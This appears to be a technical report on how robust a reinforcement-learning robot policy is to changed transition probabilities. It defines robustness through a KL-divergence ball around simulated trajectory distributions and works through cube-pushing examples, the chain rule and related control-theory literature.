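# Robustness of a Reinforcement-Learning Policy to Changed Transition Probabilities, Measured by KL Divergence between Trajectory Distributions

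## Policies, trajectories and the gap between simulation and reality

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot's control program, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. This takes a great many trials, which are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous on real machines, so engineers commonly run them in a simulator and then transfer the result to hardware. No simulator matches the world exactly, so the same action in the same situation can have different consequences on the hardware. Behaviour that scored well in simulation may then score much worse.

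Behaviour is robust if it still performs well after such a change, but this definition doesn't specify how large the change can be or how much performance must remain. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (Noorani, Mavridis and Baras, 2022) proposes a precise version, in which performance must stay good with high probability in every environment that is statistically close to the simulated one. Two environments are close if the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distributions of runs they produce is small.

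### Policies and trajectories

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution p₀ over initial states, transition probabilities P, a reward function r and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each time step the agent observes the state s, takes an action a and receives the reward r(s, a). The environment then moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. For a robot arm that pushes a cube across a table, the state might consist of the positions and speeds of the joints and the cube, and an action might be a small change in the motors' target joint positions.

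A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) that the agent takes action a in state s. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action in each state. In current practice the policy is nearly always a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters.

One run of the policy produces a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on to the end of the episode. Its return is the total reward, with later rewards discounted if γ is below 1:

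R(τ) = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

If no single reward exceeds r_max and the episode has T steps, the return cannot exceed R_max = r_max (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ). With one point per step over 500 steps, that limit is about 99 for γ = 0.99 and 500 without discounting.

The return varies from run to run because chance enters at three places: the initial state, the policy's choices and the environment's responses. The probability of a whole trajectory is the product of all these chances:

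ρ(τ) = p₀(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

Two pushes of the cube from a fixed start show the effect of changing the transition probabilities. If the policy chooses to push with probability 0.8 each time, and a push in simulation moves the cube as intended with probability 0.9, the probability of two successful pushes in a row is (0.8 × 0.9)², or 0.518. If the real cube moves as intended only 70% of the time, the probability falls to 0.314. The ratio of the second probability to the first is (0.7/0.9)². The 0.8s cancel because the agent uses the same policy in both environments. Any difference between the simulated trajectory distribution ρ and the deployed distribution ρ̂ must therefore come from the initial states or the transitions.

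*Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (Yu, Huey and colleagues, 2026) models simulation and reality as two MDPs that differ only in their transition probabilities, P in simulation and P̂ in reality. Noorani and colleagues allow the initial-state distribution to change as well. Both set-ups leave out the sensors, which introduce further errors on a real robot.

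The policy still affects the comparison because it determines which states the agent reaches, and so whether a faulty part of the simulator matters. If the simulator misrepresents what happens when a cube balances on its corner, the error will hardly affect a policy that keeps the cube flat.

### Why simulators differ from reality

*The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), catalogues the sources of simulation error, of which contact is among the worst. Real materials deform under pressure, friction varies with the relative speed of the surfaces, and two touching objects can alternate between sticking, slipping and separating. To keep the computation fast, simulators replace all this with contact at single points, simplified friction laws or a spring and damper. *PGDG* (2026), which presents a method for generating training data for two-armed robots,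 reports that unexpected slipping was the dominant failure when the real system handled cardboard. It attributes the slipping mainly to friction and to the give of the material, since the simulator treated the cardboard as rigid, although its surface compresses and its edges round off.

A simulator with the correct physical laws still needs accurate values for mass, inertia and friction coefficients. These can be hard to measure, and some of them drift as parts wear and warm up. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), a benchmark for a robot arm, a plastic bin was far lighter in reality than in the simulator, so it moved too easily when the robot touched it. One of the policies put a single object into the bin in all nine simulated episodes and in three of the nine real ones.

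Delay also contributes to the gap. Simulated motors typically deliver the commanded torque at once, whereas real ones lag, have dead zones around zero speed, and receive commands through electronics and communication links that add further delays. For *KlaskTron* (2026), a physical platform on which learned policies compete, the first policies trained with idealised motor controllers failed immediately on the hardware, which could not execute their commands. Their training had included domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's parameters at random so that the policy does not depend on any one setting. Transfer worked once the developers added a motor model learned from data.

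Delay can also violate the MDP's Markov assumption. If a motor is still carrying out the previous command, the next state depends on an earlier action, and the product formula no longer holds as written. The standard fix is to include recent commands in the state. A draining battery also requires a larger state, because available torque falls with voltage, and voltage depends on how hard the robot has been working.

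Uneven ground and debris disturb a walking robot in patterns correlated over space and time, but simulators usually ignore these patterns or replace them with simple Gaussian noise. *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Large State Spaces* (Ramesh, Sessa and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car. Nobody can model every variation in road conditions, brightness and tyre pressure, all of which change over time.

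Training can make these errors matter more than their size suggests, because a learning algorithm searches for whatever earns reward, and a flaw in the simulator may be the easiest source of it. When Yu and colleagues optimised policies for a robot hand in simulation without constraints, the policies did well there but performed drastically worse on hardware. In a ball-pushing task, the hand had learned to strike the table hard and trap the ball using contact behaviour peculiar to the simulator.

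### A policy that did worse on hardware

The cube-pushing arm has a real counterpart in *Estimate, Don't Imitate* (2026), where Shcherba, Abel and colleagues used reinforcement learning in simulation to train a policy that pushes a cube to a target position and orientation with a Panda robot arm. The policy needs to know where the cube is, so they added a second network that estimates this from camera images, and deployed the policy unchanged.

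In simulation the combination succeeded in 99.2% of 1,000 episodes. On the physical arm it succeeded in 19 of 25 episodes, or 76%. Of the six failures, four ran out of time and in two the cube left the workspace. A safety check on the joint limits stopped the robot in two further attempts, and if these count as failures the success rate is 70.4%.

According to Shcherba and colleagues, simulation and reality differed mainly in dynamics. The real cube responded differently to the same actions and turned too far or not far enough. This was most noticeable in sharp rotations, for which the policy pivots the cube on a corner, sometimes with the edge of the robot's wrist. Small errors in contact geometry caused the robot to repeat motions without making progress. The polystyrene cube also wore down during the experiments, and its dented corners made this manoeuvre harder to reproduce.

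Twenty-five episodes give only a rough estimate of the success rate. The exact 95% binomial interval for 19 successes runs from about 55% to 91%, which is still well below the simulated figure. It is less certain how much of the drop came from changed transition probabilities, because errors in the camera-based estimate of the cube's position also contributed and the experiment did not separate the causes. The successful episodes also took longer, averaging 78.2 control steps against 26.1 in simulation, so they would have earned less under a reward that penalises time.

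If simulation inflated every policy's score by the same amount, one could still pick the best policy in simulation and discount its score. In *SO-101 Bench*, every policy succeeded more often in simulation than on the robot, by 9 to 31 percentage points, but comparisons between policies carried over. Khor and Weng (2025), in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, found weaker agreement among 13 walking policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. They ranked the policies by how well the real robot stepped in place without disturbance. This ranking had a correlation below 0.25 with every ranking from simulation, and a negative one with the ranking by reward recorded during training. In a second test, with five policies on difficult ground, simulated and real rankings agreed perfectly under one reward function and correlated at −0.3 under another that scored only stability. Both samples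 are small, and the policies came from just two training runs, so they were probably more similar than the ones in *SO-101 Bench* and therefore harder to rank.

All of these figures describe what Aljalbout and colleagues call the performance gap, the difference between a policy's expected return in simulation and in reality. They distinguish it from the reality gap, the difference between the environments themselves. A policy can tolerate a large reality gap or fail at a small one, so successful transfer does not require a perfect simulator. But a guarantee made before deployment has to start from a measure of the difference between the environments, or between the runs they produce.

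### KL divergence

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. For trajectories in deployment and in simulation it is

D(ρ̂, ρ) = Σ ρ̂(τ) log( ρ̂(τ) / ρ(τ) ),

with the sum over all trajectories, or an integral where states are continuous. In words, it is the average of the logarithm of ρ̂/ρ, with the average taken over deployment. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are equal.

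A single push of the cube has two outcomes and makes the arithmetic short. The cube moves as intended with probability 0.9 in simulation and 0.7 in reality, so the divergence is

0.7 log(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.1) = −0.176 + 0.330 = 0.154 nats.

Someone who watches real pushes without knowing whether they follow the real or the simulated probabilities gains, on average, 0.154 nats of evidence per push in favour of the real ones. After about twenty pushes the evidence totals 3 nats, or odds of roughly 20 to 1.

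Swapping the two distributions means averaging over the simulated probabilities instead, which changes the result to 0.9 log(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.3), or 0.116 nats. KL divergence is therefore asymmetric, and not a distance in the ordinary sense. The difference is greatest when one of the distributions excludes an outcome. If real pushes never went wrong, D(ρ̂, ρ) would be log(1/0.9), about 0.105 nats. If they went wrong 10% of the time and the simulator gave this probability zero, D(ρ̂, ρ) would be infinite. With the deployment distribution first, the divergence can stay small when the simulator includes events that never happen, but it is infinite when the simulator rules out events that do. A deterministic simulator rules out nearly everything. One with Gaussian noise on the next state, like the model that Ramesh and colleagues use, rules out nothing, though it may make some real events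 extremely improbable.

KL divergence also counts every difference between trajectories, whether or not it affects the reward. If the simulated cube always moves smoothly to the target and the real cube wobbles but always arrives, the divergence is positive even though the success rates are the same.

### A running example

This report uses an invented example from here on. Suppose a policy can earn an undiscounted return of at most 500 points per episode, and its runs in simulation end in one of three ways. A return above 400 counts as good performance.

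| Return | Probability in simulation | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.90 | good |
| 420 | 0.08 | good |
| 100 | 0.02 | failure |

The mean return is 450 + 33.6 + 2 = 485.6, and the simulated failure rate is 2%. The mean is a poor measure of failure risk. If failures became three times as common in deployment, and the two good outcomes kept their relative frequencies, the mean would fall only to 469.9, a loss of about 3%.

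The direct way to learn the deployed failure rate is to run the policy on the real system and count failures. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) starts from the difficulty that real trials are hard to run in large numbers, while simulated ones are easy. After 25 real runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 11% at 95% confidence. The simulator can supply thousands of runs, but they come from ρ, not ρ̂. If all we know about deployment is an upper limit on D(ρ̂, ρ), how far above 2% can the failure rate rise?

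## The definition of a (ξ, δ, ε)-robust policy

Before anyone can work out how far the failure rate might rise, they have to settle which deployments to consider and which runs count as failures. Noorani and colleagues do this with three numbers: a threshold ξ for the return, a tolerated failure probability δ and a radius ε for the KL ball. A policy π with simulated trajectory distribution ρ is (ξ, δ, ε)-robust if

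Pr[R(τ) > ξ] ≥ 1 − δ for τ drawn from ρ̂, whenever D(ρ̂, ρ) ≤ ε,

where ρ̂ is the trajectory distribution that the same policy produces in a perturbed environment. To call the policy in the running example (400, 0.1, 0.05)-robust is to claim that it earns more than 400 points in at least 90% of its runs, in every environment whose trajectory distribution lies within 0.05 nats of the simulated one.

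### What may change in deployment

The perturbed MDP differs from the original only in its initial-state distribution, p̂₀ instead of p₀, and its transition probabilities, P̂ instead of P. If the owner of the robot arm wants the cube moved somewhere else, the reward function changes and the definition no longer applies. The policy also keeps the parameters it had at the end of training.

A change in the initial states counts toward the radius even if every push works exactly as simulated. Suppose the cube starts out rotated in 10% of simulated episodes and 30% of real ones. This change alone contributes 0.154 nats, by the same calculation as in the single-push example with those probabilities.

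The same policy must generate both distributions, so the definition excludes some distributions close to ρ. For example, if the policy pushes with probability 0.8 in a given state, no environment can make it push with probability 0.5 in that state. A distribution with the 0.5 probability may lie inside the KL ball, but it can't arise in deployment. A proof that covers the whole ball is therefore sufficient, though it may cover more distributions than necessary.

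Each policy also has its own ρ, and so its own ball. If a real table differs from simulation only in its contacts with the cube's corners, it may lie well inside the ball of a policy that keeps the cube flat and far outside the ball of a policy that pivots the cube on a corner. So the guarantees of two policies with the same ξ, δ and ε can cover different environments.

### Every environment, but not every run

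Noorani and colleagues introduce a single ρ̂ and state the condition on it without an explicit quantifier. The condition has to hold for every ρ̂. If one suitable environment were enough, the simulator itself would qualify, because its divergence from itself is zero.

One environment inside the ball can therefore refute a claim of robustness. If failures in the running example triple to 6%, as before, the divergence is

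0.06 log(0.06/0.02) + 0.94 log(0.94/0.98) = 0.027 nats,

so the policy cannot be (400, 0.05, 0.03)-robust. It makes no difference how likely anyone thinks this environment is, because the definition puts no probabilities on environments. The probability 1 − δ refers to runs within one environment.

Suppose a company installs the policy in 100 workshops, all inside the ball. The policy never fails in 99 of them and always fails in the other. The overall failure rate is 1%, but the policy is not robust for any δ below 1, because every run fails in one permitted environment. Someone who averages performance over randomly varied simulators could easily miss this.

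The definition takes the worst case over environments but not over individual runs, so it tolerates some failures within each environment. Noorani's doctoral dissertation, *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Risk-Sensitivity* (2023), illustrates the reason with road accidents. By a rough calculation from American statistics, the daily risk of dying in a crash is below one in a million. People accept that risk and travel, but someone who planned only for the worst possible day would find even a walk too dangerous. Noorani argues that designing for the worst case can likewise produce policies too conservative to be useful.

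### How the three numbers trade off

A policy that satisfies the definition for one triple also satisfies it for any lower ξ, higher δ or smaller ε, because a lower threshold is easier to reach, a higher δ permits more failures, and a smaller ball contains fewer environments. Noorani and colleagues write the failure probability as δ(ξ, ε), a function of the other two parameters. This is probably the most useful way to read the definition. A reader can set ξ to the return they need and ε to the amount of change they expect, then look for the smallest δ that satisfies the definition.

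For the running example with ξ = 400 and a ball of radius close to zero, that δ is close to the simulated failure rate of 2%. Increasing ξ to 450 raises δ to about 10%, because the runs that return 420 now fail too. Enlarging the ball also raises δ. An environment where 10% of returns are at or below 400, and the higher returns keep their relative proportions, lies 0.084 nats from simulation. Any ball at least that large therefore requires δ to be 0.1 or more.

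Some triples are uninformative because every policy satisfies the definition when δ = 1, which permits failure in every run, or when the threshold is below the lowest return the reward function allows. Finding informative triples is much harder. Noorani and colleagues remark that it cannot be done in general, although they derive some for policies trained on an exponential criterion.

### Why a probability and not an average

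Robust control and robust reinforcement learning more often optimize the worst-case expected return. Noorani objects that an expectation can hide unlikely but consequential trajectories. The expected return can even rise when failures become more common. Suppose that in the running example, the runs that used to return 420 all disappear in deployment, so that 96.5% of runs return 500 and 3.5% return 100. The mean rises slightly, from 485.6 to 486.0, while the failure rate rises from 2% to 3.5%.

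The average is still the better measure if the owner runs the system thousands of times and cares only about the total. A threshold suits tasks where a bad run does harm that good runs cannot offset, such as when a robot drops what it is carrying.

A single threshold does not account for how bad a failure is. With ξ = 400, returns of 399 and 0 both count as failures. A designer can address this by setting several requirements at once, such as at most 10% of runs at or below 400 points and at most 1% at or below 50. The form δ(ξ, ε) allows this because it gives a failure probability for every threshold.

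### Why the deployment distribution comes first

The order of the arguments in D(ρ̂, ρ) determines which environments the guarantee can cover. Deployment A below is the one just described, where one of the simulated outcomes disappears. Deployment B keeps all the simulated outcomes and adds a run with zero return, which has probability one in a thousand. To simplify the arithmetic, each return stands for a single trajectory.

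| | Simulation | Deployment A | Deployment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return 500 | 0.90 | 0.965 | 0.90 |
| Return 420 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Return 100 | 0.02 | 0.035 | 0.019 |
| Return 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Failure rate | 2% | 3.5% | 2% |
| D(ρ̂, ρ) in nats | 0 | 0.087 | infinite |
| D(ρ, ρ̂) in nats | 0 | infinite | 0.001 |

Deployment A lies inside the ball of radius 0.09. The missing outcome adds nothing to the average because it never occurs in deployment. Deployment B lies outside every ball of finite radius, although its failure rate is the same as in simulation and its mean return is only 0.1 points lower. Noorani and colleagues set the divergence to infinity unless ρ̂ is absolutely continuous with respect to ρ, which means that ρ̂ gives positive probability only to events that have positive probability under ρ.

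The policy in the example is therefore (99, δ, ε)-robust for every positive δ and ε, since no environment in any ball can produce a return below 100. This apparent robustness to unlimited change reflects only the fact that the simulator never produces a return below 100. If real motors occasionally burn out and simulated ones never do, the real robot is outside every ball.

If the simulator's transitions are deterministic, only the frequencies of the initial states can change within the ball. Adding a small probability of failure to the simulator can bring a deployment that has such failures much closer. For example, if the simulator gave the run with a return of 0 a probability of one in 10,000, taken from the runs with a return of 100, deployment B would be only 0.0014 nats away.

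With the arguments swapped, the ball would admit B and exclude A. It could then include trajectories that the simulator cannot generate, and no amount of simulation would reveal their returns, though allowing for them might seem more cautious. With the deployment distribution first, every distribution in the ball reweights trajectories that the simulator can produce, so simulated runs can in principle reveal the worst case. This order also permits an exact identity between KL divergence and the logarithm of an exponential average, on which Noorani and colleagues base their bounds.

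### Earlier work in control theory and economics

Control theorists were using the same kind of constraint in the 1990s, but they called KL divergence relative entropy. In *Minimax optimal control of stochastic uncertain systems with relative entropy constraints*, Petersen, James and Dupuis (2000) described an uncertain system by limiting the relative entropy between a nominal noise distribution and a perturbed one. They had presented the idea at a conference under the same title (1997).

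Petersen (2006), in *Minimax LQG Control*, develops the method for linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise. The nominal model has a distribution μ over a single list of random quantities: the initial state, and the disturbance and measurement error at every time step. The real system obeys the same equations, but its list follows an unknown distribution ν. With a fixed controller, the list determines the whole path, so a limit on D(ν, μ) constrains entire paths rather than single steps. Here too, the perturbed distribution is the first argument of D.

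Petersen's limit is not always a fixed radius. It has the form

D(ν, μ) ≤ d + ½ E_ν[ Σ ‖z(k)‖² ],

where d is a constant and z(k) is a chosen combination of the state and the control action at step k. If z is always zero, this is a KL ball of radius d. Otherwise the allowance grows as the system moves further or the controller works harder. That is sensible when part of the error comes from dynamics that the model leaves out, such as stray capacitance in a circuit, because those effects depend on what the system is doing. Noorani and colleagues' ball has no such term. It also excludes sensor errors, which Petersen includes through the measurement noise.

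The relative-entropy limit generalises an older description of uncertainty, in which engineers bounded a disturbance's energy, the sum of its squares over time. If the noise is Gaussian with unit variance and the real system adds a fixed disturbance to it, the relative entropy is half the disturbance's energy. Petersen also gives a practical reason for using relative entropy. It turns the worst-case problem into a risk-sensitive control problem, for which solution methods already existed.

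Economists applied the constraint to decision makers who distrust their own models. In *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2006) consider someone who fears that the data come from a perturbed version of an approximating model. They limit the relative entropy of the perturbation. The approximating model can be a probability distribution over whole paths in continuous time. They connect this problem to max–min expected utility, Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory that people judge an option by its lowest expected utility over a set of probability models.

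Hansen and Sargent (2011) apply similar assumptions to a government that doesn't know the correct model of the economy. The correct model must be absolutely continuous with respect to the government's own over finite intervals, and its discounted relative entropy must be limited. This leaves so many candidates that the government cannot work out the correct one from past observations. A robot's designer who knows only the radius ε is in a similar position, since ε limits the total size of the discrepancy but the designer can't tell from it whether the cause is friction, delay or a worn cube.

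Noorani and colleagues write that existing work lacked a formal definition of robust reinforcement learning and a connection between it and exponential criteria. The uncertainty set was not new. They cite Hansen and Sargent's book *Robustness*, but not the paper by Petersen and colleagues. Their definition adds a requirement on the return. Petersen and colleagues minimise the worst expected cost, and Hansen and Sargent work with the lowest expected utility, so neither group explicitly limits the share of bad runs. Noorani and colleagues set that limit and apply it to a policy learned by trial and error.

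Noorani and colleagues may have added the definition after releasing the preprint in 2022, since an early version does not list a definition of robustness among its contributions. Noorani's dissertation contained the definition by 2023, in nearly the same words as the paper published in *IEEE Transactions on Cybernetics* in 2025.

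## How errors in single transitions add up to a trajectory-level divergence

The radius ε limits the divergence between distributions of whole trajectories. Engineers who compare a simulator with a robot usually measure single transitions, such as where the cube ends up after one push. The chain rule for KL divergence converts errors in single transitions into a trajectory divergence, so engineers can use it to calculate how much physical change a given ε allows.

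### The chain rule

The probability of a trajectory is a product, so the logarithm of ρ̂(τ)/ρ(τ) is a sum. The policy's factors π(a | s) are the same in both environments and cancel, which leaves

log( ρ̂(τ)/ρ(τ) ) = log( p̂₀(s₀)/p₀(s₀) ) + Σₜ log( P̂(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) / P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) ).

D(ρ̂, ρ) is the average of this quantity over deployed trajectories. The first term averages to the divergence between the initial-state distributions. For each of the others, hold the state and action at step t fixed and average over the next state, which the real system draws from P̂. The result is the KL divergence between P̂ and P for that state and action. Averaging again, over the states and actions that occur in deployment, gives

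D(ρ̂, ρ) = D(p̂₀, p₀) + E_ρ̂[ Σₜ D( P̂(· | sₜ, aₜ), P(· | sₜ, aₜ) ) ].

In the earlier two-push example, the policy pushes with probability 0.8 at each step, and each push adds 0.154 nats to the divergence. If the only other action is to wait, which has the same effect in both environments, the policy makes 1.6 pushes on average and the trajectory divergence is 1.6 × 0.154, or 0.246 nats.

*Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) proves this result for MDPs that differ only in their transitions. It groups the sum by state and action, so each pair contributes its expected number of visits times its divergence. The paper studies how many episodes a learning algorithm needs to find a good policy, which depends on how fast the algorithm gathers evidence about which environment it is in. The proof allows the agent's choices to depend on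 everything it has seen so far, so the cancellation also holds for a controller with memory.

The policy terms no longer cancel if the policy behaves differently in deployment. *A Variational Perturbative Approach to Planning in Graph-based Markov Decision Processes* (2019) gives the general formula, which contains a ratio of policies as well as a ratio of transitions. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) proves the opposite special case, in which two policies act in the same environment, so the transitions cancel and the policies' divergences remain. The calculation would need both ratios if a robot kept learning after deployment. It would also need both if the robot's camera misjudged the cube's position, as in the experiment by Shcherba and colleagues, because the robot would choose different actions in the same true state.

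### Longer episodes use up more of the radius

KL divergences are never negative, so an error at one step cannot offset an error at another. For a Markov chain that starts in its long-run distribution, *Policy evaluation from a single path* (2022) derives that the divergence over n steps equals the divergence between the initial-state distributions plus n times the average divergence per step, so it grows linearly with n.

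Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, use the same chain rule to bound the trajectory divergence from above. They estimate the transition probabilities from samples and show that, with high probability, every estimate lies within κ nats of the truth. The trajectory divergence over H steps is then at most Hκ. This bound holds simultaneously for all the policies they consider, including one they select after seeing the data. Their divergence puts the estimated model first and the real system second, the reverse of Noorani and colleagues' order. The chain rule holds in either order, but it averages the per-step divergences over trajectories from whichever environment comes first.

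A value of ε therefore means little without the episode length. A ball of radius ε = 0.05 allows 0.005 nats per step over 10 steps, but only 0.00025 nats per step over 200.

Discounting rewards doesn't reduce the divergence. With γ = 0.99, the reward at the 500th step is weighted by less than 1%, but an error in that step's transition adds as much to the divergence as the same error in the first. If an episode never ends and the simulator keeps making the same error, the divergence is infinite. Lu and Yi study endless episodes and cut off each trajectory once the remaining discounted costs are small enough. With γ = 0.99 and costs of at most 1 per step, the discounted costs remaining after 461 steps total less than 1.

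### Errors count only where the deployed policy goes

Two of the environments that Darwiche Domingues and colleagues construct for their proofs differ only in the effect of one action, taken in one state at one step of the episode. That action leads to the rewarding state with probability 0.5 in the first environment and, say, 0.6 in the second. Each time the agent takes it in the first environment, the divergence grows by 0.020 nats. If the agent never takes it, the two environments produce the same distribution of trajectories, so the divergence is zero.

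The trajectory divergence depends on how often the policy visits each state and action in deployment, which can differ from how often it does so in simulation. Suppose a policy repeats a push until it works. It needs 1.11 pushes on average at the simulator's 90% success rate and 1.43 at a real success rate of 70%. With a divergence of 0.154 nats per push, the total is 1.43 × 0.154 = 0.22 nats, but using the simulator's push count would give 0.17. If real pushes worked only 30% of the time, the total would be 3.4 nats, but the simulator's count would give 1.1. The physical arm did repeat motions without progress in Shcherba and colleagues' experiment, so this mistake is easy to make in practice.

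By the chain rule, the same simulator error can give two policies very different divergences. Suppose the simulator is wrong only about pushes on the cube's corners, which again work 90% of the time in simulation and 70% in reality. A policy that makes ten such pushes per episode has a divergence of 1.54 nats, while a policy that makes one such push every ten episodes has a divergence of 0.015 nats. A radius of 0.05 therefore covers the worn cube only for the second policy. To compare how well the two policies would cope with the worn cube, an engineer has to evaluate each at its own radius. If either policy is retrained, its divergence has to be recalculated because the new version may visit different states.

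### A Gaussian example

Suppose the simulator predicts the cube's next position and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. In reality the noise has the same size, but the mean is off by Δ. For a next position x and a simulated mean μ, the logarithm of the ratio of probability densities is

[ (x − μ)² − (x − μ − Δ)² ] / (2σ²).

In deployment the first square averages σ² + Δ² and the second averages σ², so each step costs Δ²/(2σ²) nats.

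If σ is 1 mm and the real cube stops 0.1 mm short on every push, each step adds 0.1²/2 = 0.005 nats to the KL divergence. An error this small would be hard to notice in a single push, but over 200 steps the divergence adds up to 1 nat. To stay within a KL ball of radius 0.05 over 200 steps, the shift per push would have to be below about 0.022 mm.

The divergence per step depends only on the ratio of error to noise. If σ were 0.5 mm in both environments, the same 0.1 mm shift would add 0.02 nats per step, four times as much, and 4 nats over the episode. If the state has several coordinates with independent noise, their divergences add, so a small error in a nearly noiseless coordinate can contribute more than a large error in a noisy one.

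The total divergence does not depend on the direction of the shifts. Two hundred shifts of 0.1 mm add 1 nat to the divergence whether they all go left or alternate between left and right. Shifts that all go left would move the cube 20 mm if the policy didn't correct it, while alternating shifts would leave it almost where it was.

### Deterministic simulators

As σ shrinks, Δ²/(2σ²) grows without limit. With no noise, the divergence is infinite if the real system's state ever differs from the predicted one, even by a thousandth of a millimetre in one episode out of a million.

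Many standard simulators have deterministic transitions. MuJoCo, a physics engine common in robot learning, is deterministic according to its documentation. Gymnasium, a library of benchmark tasks, offers ten environments built on MuJoCo whose only randomness is Gaussian noise in the initial state. In these environments, a KL ball of finite radius allows changes only in how episodes start.

Noorani and colleagues run some of their experiments on Cart-Pole, a benchmark in which a moving cart balances a hinged pole. They train with a pole length of 0.5 and test with lengths from 0.2 to 0.8. The standard equations for Cart-Pole are deterministic, as *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) points out. Unless the simulator adds noise, any change in pole length makes the divergence infinite, so no (ξ, δ, ε) guarantee covers the tests. Good results would then be evidence of robustness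 in the ordinary sense but would not meet the definition. Some other measures avoid this problem. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that uncertainty sets based on total variation or Wasserstein distance can include outcomes that the original model rules out.

### Adding noise to the simulator

The usual way to keep the KL divergence finite is to make the transitions random, but the noise has to affect every quantity that the error changes, and in every combination. *DiSProD* (2023), which presents a planning method, adds Gaussian noise to the force on the cart in Cart-Pole. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* adds it to the pole's angle after each action. Both add noise for their own experiments, not to keep a KL divergence finite, and neither kind would make it finite for a changed pole length. A longer pole turns more slowly under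 the same force, which alters its angular velocity, and noise on the angle leaves the next angular velocity exactly predictable. Noise on the force does change the velocities of both cart and pole, but through a single random number, so only certain pairs of velocities can occur, and a different pole length produces different pairs.

The real system must also be noisy for the divergence to be finite. A Gaussian distribution gives any single point probability zero, so a perfectly repeatable robot has infinite divergence from a simulator with Gaussian noise. Kim and Sreenath (2026) make the same observation about sampled next states in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization under Dynamics Uncertainty*. If a simulator supplies m equally likely next states, moving all the probability to the worst one gives a divergence of log m nats, and in a continuous space the divergence is infinite.

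When the real noise has standard deviation σ̂ and the simulated noise σ, the cost per step becomes

log(σ/σ̂) + (σ̂² + Δ²)/(2σ²) − ½.

The table applies this to 200 pushes with the mean off by 0.1 mm. In the middle column, the real noise always equals the simulated noise. In the last column, the real noise stays at 1 mm, as it would if an engineer could adjust only the simulator.

| Simulated noise σ | Divergence if real noise is equal | Divergence if real noise is 1 mm |
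|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | infinite |
| 0.5 mm | 4 nats | 165 nats |
| 1 mm | 1 nat | 1 nat |
| 2 mm | 0.25 nats | 64 nats |
| 10 mm | 0.01 nats | 362 nats |

Doubling the noise in the simulator alone raises the divergence from 1 nat to 64, even though the divergence falls as noise increases in the middle column. It rises because 200 pushes as steady as the real ones would be very unlikely in the noisier simulator. An engineer therefore has to measure the real variation and match it closely in the simulator.

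Adding noise to the simulator also changes what the guarantee covers. The distribution ρ now describes the noisy simulator, so the simulated failure rate must be measured in noisy runs. A policy that fails in 2% of noiseless runs may fail more often with noise. The guarantee then covers real systems whose run-to-run variation is close to the added noise and whose mean behaviour differs only slightly from the simulator's. The size of the noise determines how large an error in millimetres corresponds to one nat, so a claim of robustness should report the noise size along with ε.

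Domain randomisation also makes the simulator random, and it can stop a lasting error from adding to the divergence at every step. For example, a simulator might pick one of 20 friction settings uniformly at random at the start of each episode and keep it throughout. If the real friction equals one of the 20, the divergence is at most log 20, or 3.0 nats, however long the episode lasts. This is because friction can be treated as part of the initial state, so reality differs from simulation only in p̂₀ and every later term in the chain rule is zero. If the real friction lies between two of the settings, the error still adds to the divergence at each step, and with otherwise deterministic transitions it generally makes the divergence infinite again.

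### Changes that don't affect the task

Differences that don't affect the reward, such as the wobble of a cube that always arrives, also add up over an episode. Suppose the arm trails a loose cable and the state includes the cable's angle. In the real workshop, a fan shifts the mean angle by a tenth of its standard deviation at each step. The cable never touches the cube and the policy ignores its angle, so the distribution of returns is the same as in simulation, but after 200 steps the divergence is 1 nat. If the simulator moved the cable without noise, the divergence would be infinite.

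The chain rule also separates the two kinds of change. Let X be the part of the trajectory that determines the return and Z the rest. The total divergence equals the divergence for X alone plus the expected divergence of Z given X, which *Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives for any such pair of variables. The fan contributes only to the second term.

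It follows that discarding information can never increase a KL divergence. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues use a version of this result for single events, which applies to failure rates. In the running example, tripling the failure rate from 2% to 6% gave a divergence of 0.027 nats, the smallest possible for that change. A real fault that tripled the failure rate would usually change many other details of the trajectories too, and so produce a larger divergence.

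Irrelevant changes make a guarantee weaker than it needs to be. ε must be at least 1 for the ball to include the workshop with the fan. A ball of that size also contains a distribution under which the policy's failure rate rises from 2% to about 43%, so a proof that covers the whole ball must allow for that rate. The engineer can avoid this by leaving the cable out of the state before calculating the divergence. The return depends only on the rest of the state, so bounding the smaller divergence is enough to bound the failure rate.

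## The lowest expected return inside the ball

Once an engineer has a radius ε, the next step is to find how far performance can fall inside a ball of that size. This section derives a lower bound on the mean return, then uses it to bound the failure probability.

The ball contains infinitely many distributions, and nobody can simulate them all. Noorani and colleagues avoid the search by using the exponential criterion

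J_β = (1/β) log E_ρ[ exp(βR) ],

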